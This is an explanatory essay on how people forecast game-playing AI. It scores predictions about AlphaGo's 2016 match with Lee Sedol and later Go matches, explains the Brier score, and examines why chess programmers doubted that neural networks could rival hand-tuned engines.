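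Five games also can't narrow the rating down much. By the usual 95 percent standard, a 4–1 result is compatible with any rating from about 3,350 to 4,430, a range more than four dan wide. The range excludes 3,140, which confirms that AlphaGo had improved since October, and it narrowly excludes 4,500. Lee could still have been the slightly stronger player and played below his usual level.

The ratings also come from games at different speeds. In the tournament behind the 3,140 rating, Silver and colleagues gave the programs about five seconds a move, though the games against Fan Hui were slower. The 3,739 rating comes from another tournament at five seconds a move. The slide with the 4,500 rating gives no time limit. Before the first game in Seoul, Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that each player would have two hours and then three countdown periods of 60 seconds. Each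 side played 90 moves in game four, so two hours allowed an average of 80 seconds a move, 16 times as long as in the tournaments. Extra time helps both sides, and it is unclear which it helped more.

### What the team said before and after

On the day of the January announcement, Silver sounded hopeful but not certain. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* quotes him as saying that he had not bet money on AlphaGo, that the team would be "very disappointed" to lose, and that humans have tricks that DeepMind was "not able to train against".

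Hassabis was more confident in public. In mid-February he told a scientific meeting in Washington that most Go players gave AlphaGo less than a 5 percent chance of winning, but that they didn't realize how much it had improved. "It's improving while I'm talking with you," he said, according to GeekWire. When Lee asked in a video call how much stronger the program had become since October, Hassabis would say only "significantly".

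His argument was sound but limited. According to the Toronto article, professionals gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10 percent chance of winning each game, which is about right for a program rated 3,140. They were judging the October version from its published games, and Hassabis knew that Lee would face a different version. But neither he nor Silver is on record with a probability from before the match, so their confidence can't be scored like a numerical forecast.

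In private the team was more worried. In the documentary's footage of the preparations, one member says there is "a real risk that we could lose the match". The film came out in 2017, after AlphaGo had won, so its makers had a reason to keep scenes that made the outcome seem uncertain. Still, those scenes are better evidence of what the team believed than anything its members recalled later.

Afterwards, Maddison said that internal tests had given the team confidence, but that nobody had expected AlphaGo to improve as much as it did. Hurley quotes Silver in 2025 describing AlphaGo as "a massive underdog", which was true of opinion in the Go world but doesn't match how Silver remembers his own view. In an interview some years after the match, he said that just before it began, everyone on the team had held up fingers to show how many games they thought AlphaGo would win. The guesses varied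 widely, and Silver said his was four.

People easily misremember having been exactly right, but Silver made this guess in front of colleagues who could contradict him. The wide spread of guesses is at least as informative, because it shows that DeepMind's developers still disagreed about how strong the program was compared with Lee after five months of testing, even though they had the same leaderboard.

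### The weakness the team knew about

Silver said he had based his guess on data. In about one game in five, AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion, a misjudgment of the position that lasted for tens of moves. It seemed to play far better than any human unless it had a delusion, in which case it would probably lose.

If that is right, a single rating was the wrong way to describe AlphaGo. If it played at 4,500 in four games out of five and always lost the fifth, its chance of beating Lee in any one game would be 0.8 × 0.997, or just under 80 percent. A player of steady strength with that chance would be rated about 3,750. So the chart's 4,500 and the published 3,739 could both be roughly correct, the first for games without a delusion and the second for all games. These figures are only rough, because Silver's one in five is a recollection and Lee would not have punished every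 delusion. But the example shows how a program could look almost unbeatable in self-play and still lose one game in five to a person.

The team knew about AlphaGo's delusions before the match in Seoul. According to Coconote's transcript, Fan Hui found a "big weakness" during his test games. A team member explains that AlphaGo understood most positions extremely well but understood some "tricky lumps of knowledge" very poorly. In such positions, it could treat a dead group of stones as alive, or the reverse. The team could not predict which positions would cause this.

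That made the problem hard to fix. A programmer can correct a faulty rule once somebody has found it, but AlphaGo's judgment was spread over millions of weights, and retraining it on one bad position would not necessarily help with the next. The team considered using an improved local search to generate a new set of training games, but there wasn't enough time. They were also a day behind on testing because they had to rerun some tests that had gone wrong. They had agreed to use version 18 only if it was a significant improvement, and then to stop changing the code. They took version 18 to Seoul, although one member said shortly before the match that delusions were "still a realistic possibility", and another that the team would not fully fix the weaknesses in time.

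So before the first game, DeepMind knew what kind of mistake could lose the match and, by Silver's account, roughly how often it occurred. DeepMind did not know which positions would cause it, or whether Lee could find one on purpose.

### Game four

AlphaGo won the first three games. In the fourth, it played Black and held a strong position for the first half. After thinking for seven or eight minutes, Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones in the center with move 78, and AlphaGo's next move was a mistake.

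*After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (WGBH, 2016) includes the value network's estimates, which Hassabis posted on Twitter during the game. At move 79 the network still gave AlphaGo about a 70 percent chance of winning, and the estimate did not drop sharply until move 87. The estimate had therefore been wrong for eight moves, four of them AlphaGo's. AlphaGo then made several strange moves and resigned after move 180. Strange moves are typical of Monte Carlo tree search in a lost position. When every sensible line loses, the search may choose moves that work only if the opponent blunders.

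Maddison said AlphaGo had put the probability of Lee's wedge at one in ten thousand. The search gives each move a bonus proportional to this probability, so a reply rated at 30 percent starts with a bonus 3,000 times as large as the wedge's. AlphaGo therefore probably spent almost no time on the wedge before Lee played it.

But that cannot be the whole explanation. In game two, AlphaGo's policy network also gave a probability of one in ten thousand to move 37, AlphaGo's own famous move, and the search found it anyway. And once Lee had played his move, AlphaGo no longer had to find it. It only had to evaluate the resulting position, and it got that wrong for eight moves. A delusion of the kind the team had described before the match can explain this error, which a failure to foresee the move cannot.

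Tuning in self-play may have contributed. Games between versions of AlphaGo were usually decided between moves 150 and 200, and the tuned formula had the program spend the most time around move 150, but Lee brought on the crisis at move 78. There is no evidence that more thinking time would have saved the game, but the team had tuned AlphaGo's use of time for the kind of game it played against itself.

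Silver cancelled the next day's sightseeing so the team could look for a bug. They found none, and the program had worked as they had built it. Ioannis Antonoglou, a member of the team, told Hurley that the bug was Lee's ingenious move. At the press conference after the game, Silver said it was hard to know when and where holes in AlphaGo's knowledge would appear, and "hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone", beSUCCESS reported.

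In game five the team made the opposite mistake. AlphaGo played an early move that looked like an error, and its evaluation stayed high while commentators thought the game was close. Silver recalls that the team was convinced it was watching another delusion. They realized only in the last few moves that AlphaGo was winning.

Huang said in June 2016 that the team had corrected the weakness from game four, and that AlphaGo would now keep its advantage after move 78. A general fix took longer. The team collected 100 positions that had caused delusions to test later programs. Silver told Communications of the ACM that AlphaZero eventually evaluated all 100 correctly by playing more games against itself, without any training aimed at those positions.

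## Scoring the outside predictions for the Lee Sedol match

Outsiders had much less information than DeepMind's team. Between the announcement on 27 January 2016 and the first game on 9 March, they had to use the *Nature* paper and the records of Fan Hui's October games to judge how AlphaGo would do against a far stronger player. Some published a probability, which makes their predictions easier to score than most forecasts from earlier years.

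### What professional players expected

On 22 February Google DeepMind (2016) announced the terms: five games without a handicap, Chinese rules, a komi of 7.5 points and a prize of $1 million. The same day, Lee Sedol predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1 (Youkyung Lee, 2016, *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*). He thought AlphaGo had been slightly weaker than him in October and had not had enough time to improve. He said that in a year or two the result would be very hard to guess.

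Lee's forecast of 5–0 or 4–1 was a good one for the program that had beaten Fan Hui. That program's rating of 3,140, against Lee's 3,515, gave it about a one in ten chance of winning any one game. On those figures, Lee had a 58 percent chance of winning 5–0 and a 33 percent chance of winning 4–1, the two most likely scores. But he wrongly assumed that he would face much the same program in March.

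The day before the first game, Lee still expected to win but no longer thought 5–0 was likely, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*. Somebody had explained AlphaGo's algorithm to him, and he now believed it might have acquired human intuition "to some extent". His forecast had improved, but only a little. The explanation could help him understand why AlphaGo played well, but not how much stronger it had become since October.

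Three of the eight other professionals whom Google DeepMind quoted in its press release also picked Lee outright, and none picked AlphaGo. Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, had thought that AI would never beat humans, or at least not within ten years. The Fan Hui result astonished him, but he still expected Lee to win in March. Lee Changho, another leading Korean player, reasoned that Google would not have issued the challenge unless it thought AlphaGo had a chance, but he picked Lee Sedol.

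Kang Dongyoon, winner of the LG Cup, an international title, based his prediction on the game records. He thought AlphaGo played very well but made huge mistakes in standard sequences of moves, and he expected it to win some of the five games but lose the match. He disagreed with people who were saying that Lee had earned a million dollars for nothing, and said he would have been afraid in Lee's place.

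Professionals normally judge an opponent this way, by replaying recent games and looking for weaknesses. This works well enough on established players, who seldom change much in five months, but less well on a program that a team is improving every day. The games against Fan Hui were also a poor test of AlphaGo's strength even in October. AlphaGo chose moves to maximize its chance of winning, not its margin, so a narrow lead over a weaker player did not mean that it was only slightly better.

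Yoo Changhyuk, the head coach of the Korean national team, said Lee would easily beat AlphaGo if it was still at the level of the Fan Hui match. He also pointed out the main problem with predicting the result, which was that nobody outside DeepMind knew how much AlphaGo had improved since then. He did not say what he expected if it had improved a lot.

Hassabis said that most Go players gave AlphaGo less than a 5 percent chance. His account is second-hand, and he had a reason to present his program as the underdog, but it matches what the players said. They had also been wrong about the October match. Fan Hui told *Nature*, in an article reprinted by Scientific American, that he had expected to win, and Toby Manning, the referee, had expected him to win too.

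### Predictions that allowed for improvement

When *Nature* asked for predictions in January, Jonathan Schaeffer, who had built the program that solved checkers, predicted that Lee would win. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy that had quickly learned to play very well but lacked experience. He also had a precedent from chess, where machines of the Deep Blue line were regularly beating grandmasters by 1989 but took another eight years to beat the world champion. He expected the last step to be much quicker in Go, and thought that more work and computing power could take AlphaGo past the top players "within a year or two". AlphaGo beat Lee less than seven weeks later. Schaeffer had expected the program to improve, but he was judging a version more than three months old and didn't allow for how much it had already improved. His point about experience was also doubtful, because AlphaGo could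 play millions of games against itself.

Hajin Lee, the secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50 percent chance. When she first heard of the challenge, she thought the challenger could have no idea how strong Lee Sedol was, but after learning more about AlphaGo, she decided that she had not known how strong it was. DeepMind may have given the same odds. A list of questions that the match organizers expected from reporters, circulated with the February press release, attributes a 50:50 estimate to DeepMind without giving a source.

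Online forecasters were divided. In mid-February, GeekWire found that the odds on the betting site BitBet favored Lee, while the crowd on Good Judgment Open, where people forecast for fun, gave AlphaGo a slightly better than even chance. BitBet's odds shifted after the article was published, and GeekWire had to update it.

One forecaster on Good Judgment Open started with a 10 percent chance for AlphaGo, based on ratings of 3,140 for AlphaGo and 3,515 for Lee. The forecaster "generously" added 5 points because DeepMind was probably still working on the program, which was more likely than Lee to improve before March. The crowd's forecast was 55 percent at the time, and the forecaster went up to 25 percent because the crowd was "likely smarter than myself".

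The forecaster mistakenly used 10 percent, AlphaGo's chance of winning a single game, as the starting figure for its chance of winning the match. AlphaGo had to win at least three games out of five, and at 10 percent a game the chance of that is below 1 percent. The allowance for improvement was also a guess, because nobody outside DeepMind had a measurement to base it on, but some allowance was better than none.

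### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way of scoring probability forecasts in 1950. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the Brier score is

(1 − p)² if the event happens, and p² if it does not.

Lower is better. Complete certainty scores 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. (Some forecasting sites add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score.)

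Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p. The score to expect is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster states, and the rest is smallest when p = q. Without the squares, a forecaster who believed the chance was 60 percent would get the best expected score by stating 100 percent.

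The table scores the predictions that included a number. Its last column shows how many rating points AlphaGo would have had to gain since October to have the predicted chance of winning a five-game match against a player rated 3,515.

| Prediction | Chance of AlphaGo winning the match | Brier score | Improvement implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| October rating, no improvement | 1% | 0.98 | 0 |
| Most Go players, according to Hassabis | Under 5% | Over 0.90 | Under 120 points |
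| Good Judgment forecaster, from ratings alone | 10% | 0.81 | 180 points |
| The same, allowing for improvement | 15% | 0.72 | 220 points |
| The same, after seeing the crowd | 25% | 0.56 | 275 points |
| Hajin Lee | 50% | 0.25 | 375 points |
| Good Judgment crowd, at one point | 55% | 0.20 | 395 points |

Predictions scored better the more they allowed for AlphaGo's improvement, but even the crowd allowed for too little. DeepMind's 2017 ratings put the improvement at about 600 points, which would have given AlphaGo a 93 percent chance of winning the match. However, those ratings partly reflect the match result.

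Predictions made in words rather than probabilities can only be given a range of scores. Schaeffer, Ke Jie, Lee Changho and Kang all picked Lee, so they must have given AlphaGo less than a 50 percent chance of winning, which means a score worse than 0.25. Kang expected a close match and might have given AlphaGo 35 percent, which would score 0.42. Lee Sedol, who at first expected to lose one game at most, would presumably have scored about as badly as the players Hassabis described.

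### Why one match cannot rank the forecasters

Once an event has happened, a forecast's Brier score depends only on the probability it gave that event. A person who thought machines always win would have said 100 percent and earned a perfect score. An error improved the Good Judgment forecaster's score. The forecast of 10 percent scores 0.81, which is lower, and so better, than the 0.98 for the probability correctly calculated from the same ratings.

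A worse forecaster can also get a better score by luck. Suppose AlphaGo's chance of winning, given everything outsiders could know in February, was 30 percent. Someone who said 30 percent would have an expected score of 0.21, and someone who said 55 percent would have one of 0.27. But the second person would score better whenever AlphaGo won, which would happen three times in ten. If both made the same forecasts for every such match, it would take about 54 matches for the better forecaster's lead to reach twice its standard error.

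The five games are not independent tests of a forecast, because a forecaster who misjudged how much AlphaGo had improved would have made the same error about every game. DeepMind was not retraining the program during the match, and Hassabis told reporters beforehand that it would need several thousand games to learn anything.

The reasoning behind the predictions can be checked without using the match result. DeepMind's handicap tests between the October and March versions show that AlphaGo had improved a great deal before it played Lee. The players who assumed it had not improved would have been wrong about that even if Lee had won.

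### The match in Seoul

AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1, the score by which Lee had predicted he would win. It secured the match by winning the first three games, on 9, 10 and 12 March. It lost the fourth on 13 March after misjudging the position for several moves, and won the fifth on 15 March.

During the games, too, experts underrated AlphaGo's position. About three hours into game one, David Silver, who could see the program's evaluation, whispered to a journalist that it was "looking good". Michael Redmond, a 9 dan professional who was commentating in English, still called the game "very close" shortly before Lee resigned. In game two Redmond was more cautious but again saw points at which Lee seemed to be ahead. Myungwan Kim, another professional, appeared quicker to see that AlphaGo was winning.

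The program's estimate was a better guide than the commentators' judgments in game one, but it was badly wrong in game four. A high estimate was good evidence, though not proof, that AlphaGo was winning. The commentators had a harder job because they had to count the territory and explain the moves to an audience during the game.

Move 37 of game two shows why professionals found AlphaGo hard to judge. AlphaGo, playing Black, played a shoulder hit on the right side of the board, placing a stone diagonally above one of Lee's on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit presses the opponent towards the edge, giving up territory there in exchange for influence over the center. Professionals usually play it on a lower line, because on the fifth line it seems to give away too much territory. Some commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, and Lee took more than ten minutes to answer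 it. The stone later turned out to work well with Black's stones elsewhere, and AlphaGo won the game.

Kang had predicted AlphaGo's defeat partly because it seemed to make mistakes in standard sequences, and some of those may have been real. But a player who always marks a program down for departing from accepted play will also mark it down for moves like this one, and so will tend to underrate a program that is better than the people judging it.

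### Ke Jie in 2017

Ke Jie said in early 2016 that he really wanted to play AlphaGo, and he did in May 2017. By then, forecasters had much better public evidence than a handful of old games against a weaker opponent. That January, AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

With a 5 percent chance of winning each of those games, professionals would have lost all 60 less than 5 percent of the time, so their real chance was probably lower. Even at 5 percent a game, Ke would have had a 14 percent chance of winning at least one game out of three and less than a 1 percent chance of winning the match. Ke would have more time to think than players had in the fast online games, which was a reason to raise these figures a little. AlphaGo Master won 3–0.

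The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that people still thought Ke had a chance, though Morse did not think Ke could have won a game. Morse was speaking nine years later and gave no percentages, so his opinion can't be scored. Lee Sedol's forecast of February 2016 can be compared with what happened. He expected that within a year or two the result of a match would be hard to guess, but fifteen months later it was easy to guess because the program was so far ahead.

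### Shin Jinseo in 2026

By 2026 nobody was asking whether the best human could beat a leading program on equal terms. When Shin Jinseo played three games against KataGo that July, he placed two stones before the program's first move, and KataGo got half a point of komi instead of the usual 7.5. David Wu, KataGo's author, had said in 2020 that KataGo was very likely much stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee.

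The time limits also favored Shin. He had five hours a game and then one 30-second countdown period, according to 이's Korean newspaper report *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승* (2026). KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds and ran on four RTX 3090s, which are consumer graphics cards. It also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

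Most observers expected Shin to lose. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, cites the Korean agency Yonhap as saying that people in the Go world would consider a single win a success. Shin aimed to win all three games, but after losing the first badly he thought even one win would be difficult. He then won the second by 4½ points and the third by 11½.

The pessimists had evidence. Professionals often play the Chinese program FineArt online with a two-stone handicap, and Morse estimates that FineArt wins about 90 percent of those games, perhaps slightly less against the very best players. If Shin had a 10 percent chance of winning each game, he would have had a 27 percent chance of winning at least one and just under a 3 percent chance of winning two or more. A forecaster who gave him that 3 percent would have scored 0.94, about as bad as the scores of the Go players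 who dismissed AlphaGo's chances in 2016.

But those results came from casual games at one minute a move. Shin's second game against KataGo lasted 299 moves and took 4 hours and 50 minutes. KataGo could have used at most 50 minutes of that, so Shin had about four hours, an average of more than a minute and a half per move, and he could spend most of it on difficult positions. The prize was also large, and he had prepared seriously for it.

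KataGo's settings may also have helped Shin. It has a mode for handicap games, which its developers trained by matching a version that searched more against one that searched less. In this mode it plays more aggressively, on the assumption that the opponent will not see as far ahead. Morse believes somebody turned some of these features down for the match, and that this probably explains the size of Shin's win in game three. The two stones put Shin about 18½ points ahead at the start, and KataGo recovered only seven of those points.

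Shin also knew his opponent far better than Lee had known AlphaGo. KataGo is open source, so anyone can download and practice against it. In game two Shin chose a long, complicated opening sequence that filled a whole corner and left KataGo less of the board to catch up on. Morse says Shin had memorized the right answers from KataGo itself. In game three he avoided fights and built up territory. Lee had prepared from an older version's games, and the 2016 predictions went wrong because AlphaGo had changed since then. The 2026 predictions went wrong because they relied on games played at a different speed and for much lower stakes.

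Morse has heard that the sponsors plan to hold the match every year. Next time they may switch the handicap mode fully on and let KataGo think during Shin's turns, while keeping the handicap at two stones. Shin's 2–1 win would then be a poor basis for a forecast, because he won against a more restricted program.

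## Testing the case that neural networks could not rival chess engines

By 2017 computers had been beating the best humans at chess for twenty years, so chess programmers faced a different question from the one about Go. It was whether a program that learned chess could overtake their engines, which people had written and tuned by hand. These programmers knew more about this than almost anyone outside DeepMind, and most of those who left a written opinion doubted it.

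### What the programmers said

Many engine authors discuss their work on TalkChess, an internet forum. On 27 May 2017 (the date given by the Chessprogramming wiki), just after AlphaGo Master had beaten Ke Jie, a member called melajara started a thread titled *Is AlphaGo approach unsuitable to chess?*, and most of the replies amounted to yes.

CheckersGuy thought networks were too slow on the hardware of the time, and wondered what one could add to evaluation functions that already worked well. Rasmus Althoff pointed out that moving one piece by one square can decide a chess game, whereas networks tend to give similar answers for similar positions. Jonathan Rosenthal, who had adapted ideas from a neural chess program to Go for his bachelor's thesis, wrote that Monte Carlo tree search "completely sucks in chess", and didn't believe AlphaGo's kind of search would ever be a good idea for the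 game. A member called lucasart thought that replacing the search with a network was "totally hopeless for chess". DeepMind presented AlphaZero just over six months later.

A few posters on one forum are a small sample, but other people describe the same consensus. Plaat recalls that before 2013 researchers widely considered neural networks too slow and too inaccurate for games, and that many master's theses had confirmed this. Silver and colleagues write in the AlphaZero paper of a "widely held belief" that alpha-beta search was inherently superior in chess and shogi. As with the ten-year forecast for Go, they had a reason to emphasize a belief they had just challenged, but here the forum posts from the time support them.

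Some people disagreed. In the May 2017 thread, kbhearn argued that nobody could say the method would fail in chess, because nobody had made the effort to try it. Existing engines were improving so well that programmers had little reason to start over.

Matthew Lai was much more confident. He had written the neural chess program Giraffe as a master's student, and DeepMind hired him after seeing his thesis. In a January 2016 post titled *Death of Giraffe, but hopefully not ML in chess!*, he told engine authors that machine learning had beaten hand-written systems almost everywhere else and that for chess "the only question is when". He gave no date, but it happened less than two years later.

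Lai did not foresee the method, however. In another TalkChess thread from about the same time, *Go has fallen to computer domination?*, Rein Halbersma asked him whether Giraffe's network would reach Stockfish's level if it were combined with MCTS. "Probably not," Lai replied, saying that chess and Go required different algorithms. He later co-authored the AlphaZero paper, which used nearly the same algorithm for both games. His answer may still have been correct for Giraffe's network, which was far smaller than AlphaZero's.

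The programmers argued that a neural network slows an engine too much, that MCTS misses tactics, that earlier learning programs had fallen short, and that hand-tuned engines kept getting better.

### The cost of a slow evaluation

An engine that takes ten times as long to evaluate each position can examine only a tenth as many in the same time, so it can't look as far ahead. Halbersma recalled that AlphaGo's networks took about three milliseconds per position, which he estimated was 1,000 to 10,000 times as long as a fast chess evaluation.

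Four days into *Is AlphaGo approach unsuitable to chess?*, Peter Österlund, who wrote the engine Texel, tested how much this mattered. He made a second version of Texel that used Giraffe's network as its evaluation function and examined about a tenth as many positions per second as the original. The table gives the results of matches between the two versions. Depth is the number of moves the search looked ahead, counting each player's moves separately.

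| Conditions | Games | Average depth, original and network version | Original's lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds a game each, plus 0.06 a move | 438 | 12.0 and 8.8 | 358 |
| 60 seconds each, plus 0.6 a move | 406 | 16.1 and 12.5 | 255 |
| Ten times as long for the network version | 1,396 | 12.4 and 12.9 | −118 |
| 500,000 positions a move each | 2,066 | 14.2 and 14.4 | −104 |

Replacing Texel's hand-written evaluation function with Giraffe's network made Texel much weaker when both versions had equal time, but more than 100 points stronger when both searched equal numbers of positions. The network therefore evaluated positions better, but it was too slow for that to help. The loss in strength at equal time shrank by about 100 points when both versions had ten times as much time.

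Österlund had already tried the reverse, putting Texel's evaluation into Giraffe. That version examined about four times as many positions per second and searched three moves deeper, yet after 16,172 games it was 3 points behind the original. This counts against lucasart's guess that Giraffe would be much stronger with a normal evaluation. But Österlund found that tactical blunders decided quite a few of the games, so they may have been a poor test of the evaluation.

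So CheckersGuy was right that networks were too slow for an ordinary engine on an ordinary processor in 2017. But this objection would no longer hold if somebody made networks faster to run or found a search that needed fewer evaluations. Österlund estimated that Giraffe's evaluation function would be about as good as Stockfish's if it ran ten times faster, and left open whether better hardware and software would ever make that possible.

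AlphaZero used a search that needed fewer evaluations. In chess it examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, or 875 times as many. The ratio was the same in shogi, where AlphaZero examined 40,000 positions a second and Elmo examined 35 million. Halbersma's estimate of this handicap was close, but AlphaZero still beat both programs. Critics disputed the conditions of the matches.

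A network can make up for examining far fewer positions by choosing which moves to search. In the thesis *Giraffe*, Lai (2015) reports that a small second network, which ranked the legal moves without looking ahead, put the best move in its top three 70 percent of the time, out of about 35 legal moves. In one minute AlphaZero examined 4.8 million positions and Stockfish 4.2 billion. A search that follows three moves at each turn gets 14 moves deep with 4.8 million positions, while one that follows six, about the best that pure alpha-beta can do in chess, gets only 12 moves deep with 4.2 billion. The example shows how much deeper a search can go by following fewer moves, though Stockfish's real search went much deeper than 12 moves because it has many other ways of discarding them.

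AlphaZero also relied on Google's TPUs, which engine authors did not have at home, so its success did not yet refute the claim that neural networks were too slow for ordinary computers.

### Search traps

The argument about tactics had better published evidence behind it than the others. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied what they call search traps. A player falls into one by making a move that lets the opponent force a win within a few moves. The trap's level is the length of that win, so a minimax search that looks one move further than the level will always find the trap.

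Such traps are very unlikely in Go, where the winner depends on territory across the whole board and games rarely end abruptly. In chess, a single attack on the king can end the game. Ramanujan and his co-authors took 200 grandmaster games, stopped each one at several points and looked for traps up to level 5. After 47 moves, counting both sides, about 12 percent of the positions contained at least one trap. Even grandmasters regularly reached positions where one wrong move lost by force.

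The researchers then gave such positions to UCT, the standard form of MCTS, and let it examine as many positions as minimax would need to find the trap. UCT rates each move from −1, a certain loss, to +1, a certain win, so a trap move should get −1. Each row of the table shows one position.

| Level of the trap | UCT's rating of the move it liked best | UCT's rating of the trap move |
|---|---|---|
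| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

At levels 5 and 7, UCT scored a losing move almost the same as the move it ranked best, because it averages results, whereas minimax assumes the best reply. If the opponent has 30 replies to the trap move, and one wins by force while the others lead to even positions, minimax rates the trap move at −1. A search that tries all 30 replies equally often rates it at −1/30, or about −0.03, which is close to the score of an even position. The average approaches −1 only if the search concentrates on the winning reply.

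In theory UCT eventually recognizes a trap, but extra time helped very little. Ramanujan and colleagues started UCT from the trap and let it examine ten times as many positions as minimax needed. It recognized the level-3 trap, but its ratings for deeper traps generally stayed above −0.15. In the level-5 trap, it spent nearly 70 percent of its time searching deeper than the win it was missing. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman wrote in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) that earlier attempts to use UCT in chess "have failed".

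So Rosenthal's low opinion of MCTS in chess was fair for the programs he knew. But these experiments tested UCT with no learned knowledge of chess. A policy network can give a forcing reply a high probability from the start. If half of the tries in the example go to the winning reply, the average is −0.5, and the search soon avoids the trap. The danger remains when the network gives the crucial move too low a probability, as AlphaGo's network did with Lee Sedol's wedge in game four. The 2010 results were good evidence that MCTS needed help with tactics in chess, but they did not rule out a network providing it.

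Lai's thesis had already raised a concern like Althoff's about similar positions. Lai expected trouble if a network received the board as yes-or-no answers, one for each type of piece on each square. In that form, moving a bishop one square changes the input as much as moving it across the board. He instead gave Giraffe the coordinates of each piece, along with other information such as which pieces attacked each square. AlphaZero later used a much larger network and learned from the kind of input Lai had thought unlikely to work. Lai had identified a real difficulty for small networks, and greater size was enough to overcome it.

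### Four programs that learned chess

The third claim was about the record of earlier programs. None of the four best-known attempts had come close to the leading engines.

| Program | What it learned | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroChess (1995) | A neural network for evaluation, used with GNU Chess's search | Won about 13 percent of games against GNU Chess |
| KnightCap (1998) | The weights of a hand-designed evaluation function | Human master level, later higher |
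| Giraffe (2015) | A neural network for evaluation and another for ranking moves | About International Master |
| DeepChess (2016) | A neural network that picks the better of two positions | Grandmaster |

Sebastian Thrun, who wrote NeuroChess, blamed its poor results partly on its slowness. According to Lai, NeuroChess's network took about a hundred times as long to run as GNU Chess's evaluation function.

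KnightCap had no neural network. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, in *KnightCap*, argue that a deep search needs a cheap evaluation, which rules networks out. Their program added up the values of hand-designed features and learned only how much each should count. It did this by temporal-difference learning, which uses the fact that a good evaluation shouldn't change much from one move to the next. If d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on are the changes in the program's evaluation over the following moves, the correction for the current position is

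d₁ + λd₂ + λ²d₃ + …

with λ = 0.7. If the evaluation rises by 10 at once and falls by 30 three moves later, the correction is 10 − 0.343 × 30, or about −0.3. Later changes count for less because the current position is less likely to be responsible for them. KnightCap applied the correction to the position at the end of the best line its search had found, because that was the position it had actually evaluated.

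KnightCap started with only the value of each piece. Playing on an internet chess server, it climbed from a rating of 1,650 to 2,150 in three days and 308 games. A later version with 5,872 features easily beat the engine Crafty when Crafty was limited to KnightCap's search depth, but faster programs that searched deeper "routinely" beat it badly. About two decades later, Österlund found that Giraffe's network also gave a better evaluation but was too slow for the improvement to make up for the lost speed.

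Baxter and colleagues also tried self-play. A version that learned from 600 games against itself scored only 11 percent against the version that had learned online, which puts it about 360 rating points behind. They explained that a program without randomness tends to repeat the same games against itself. Buchner, who worked on a learning chess program called FUSc#, says in *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) that by 2008 it was common sense that self-play gave unsatisfying results in chess.

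AlphaZero added random noise to its move probabilities so that its games would differ, and it played some 44 million of them, according to Buchner. That is more than 70,000 times as many as KnightCap played in its self-play experiment. The FUSc# team had estimated that its program needed more than 50,000 games. The early failures came from experiments far too small to show what self-play could do.

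Giraffe came closest to AlphaZero's approach. Its network took each position as 363 numbers. Giraffe started with a function that only counted material, then improved through self-play for about 72 hours on a 20-core computer. To vary the games, Lai took five million positions from existing computer games and made one random move in each before Giraffe played on.

Lai tested Giraffe on 1,500 positions that require strategic judgment rather than deep calculation. When Giraffe examined about 120,000 positions a move, it scored 9,211 points out of 15,000. Texel scored 8,494 with nearly the same number, and Stockfish 5 scored 10,505 with slightly fewer. Lai therefore had reason to call his network's understanding comparable with that of strong engines. In games, however, Giraffe was rated around 2,400, almost 1,000 points below Stockfish 5.

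David, Netanyahu and Wolf (2016), in *DeepChess*, trained a network on several million recorded games without giving it the rules of chess. It learned to choose the better of two positions. They describe the program as playing at grandmaster level and on a par with state-of-the-art engines, although by 2016 the strongest engines were far beyond any grandmaster.

Learning programs improved from an occasional win against GNU Chess to grandmaster strength in 21 years, although the failures of these four programs, taken alone, support the skeptics. All four were small projects, and Lai said he had built Giraffe in about four months. A forecaster who remembered how much DeepMind had spent on AlphaGo should not have expected a large company to be limited to what one student could do.

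### A moving target

A learning program also had to catch up with engines that kept improving. ChessBase, a chess software and news company, dates the last big leap before AlphaZero to the engines Fruit and Rybka, more than ten years earlier. Progress after that was slow but consistent, according to *History of chess engines*. In Lai's comparison, an engine based on Fruit 2.1, from 2005, had a rating of 2,685, and Stockfish 5, from 2014, had 3,387, an average gain of nearly 80 points a year.

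Stockfish's developers made much of this progress through mass testing. Volunteers lend their computers to play thousands of games between the current version and one with a small change, and the developers keep the change only if the results show it helps. This method can detect an improvement of a few rating points, which no programmer could notice by watching games.

This was a strong reason to expect that a hobbyist with a neural network would not catch up, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody would, because it set no limit on how fast a learning program could improve. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, was public evidence that such a program might improve very fast. In the TalkChess thread *We are doomed*, Daniel Shawul wrote that a program could most likely learn everything the chess world knew about evaluation from self-play "in a couple of hours". AlphaZero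 later passed Stockfish after four hours of training. In the same thread, a member called Michel held to the older view that a network would need to be much better than Stockfish's evaluation to make up for being slower.

### Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, so other programmers built their own versions. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program begun in 2018, uses the same method. Volunteers' computers generated its training games, and it runs on graphics cards that anyone can buy.

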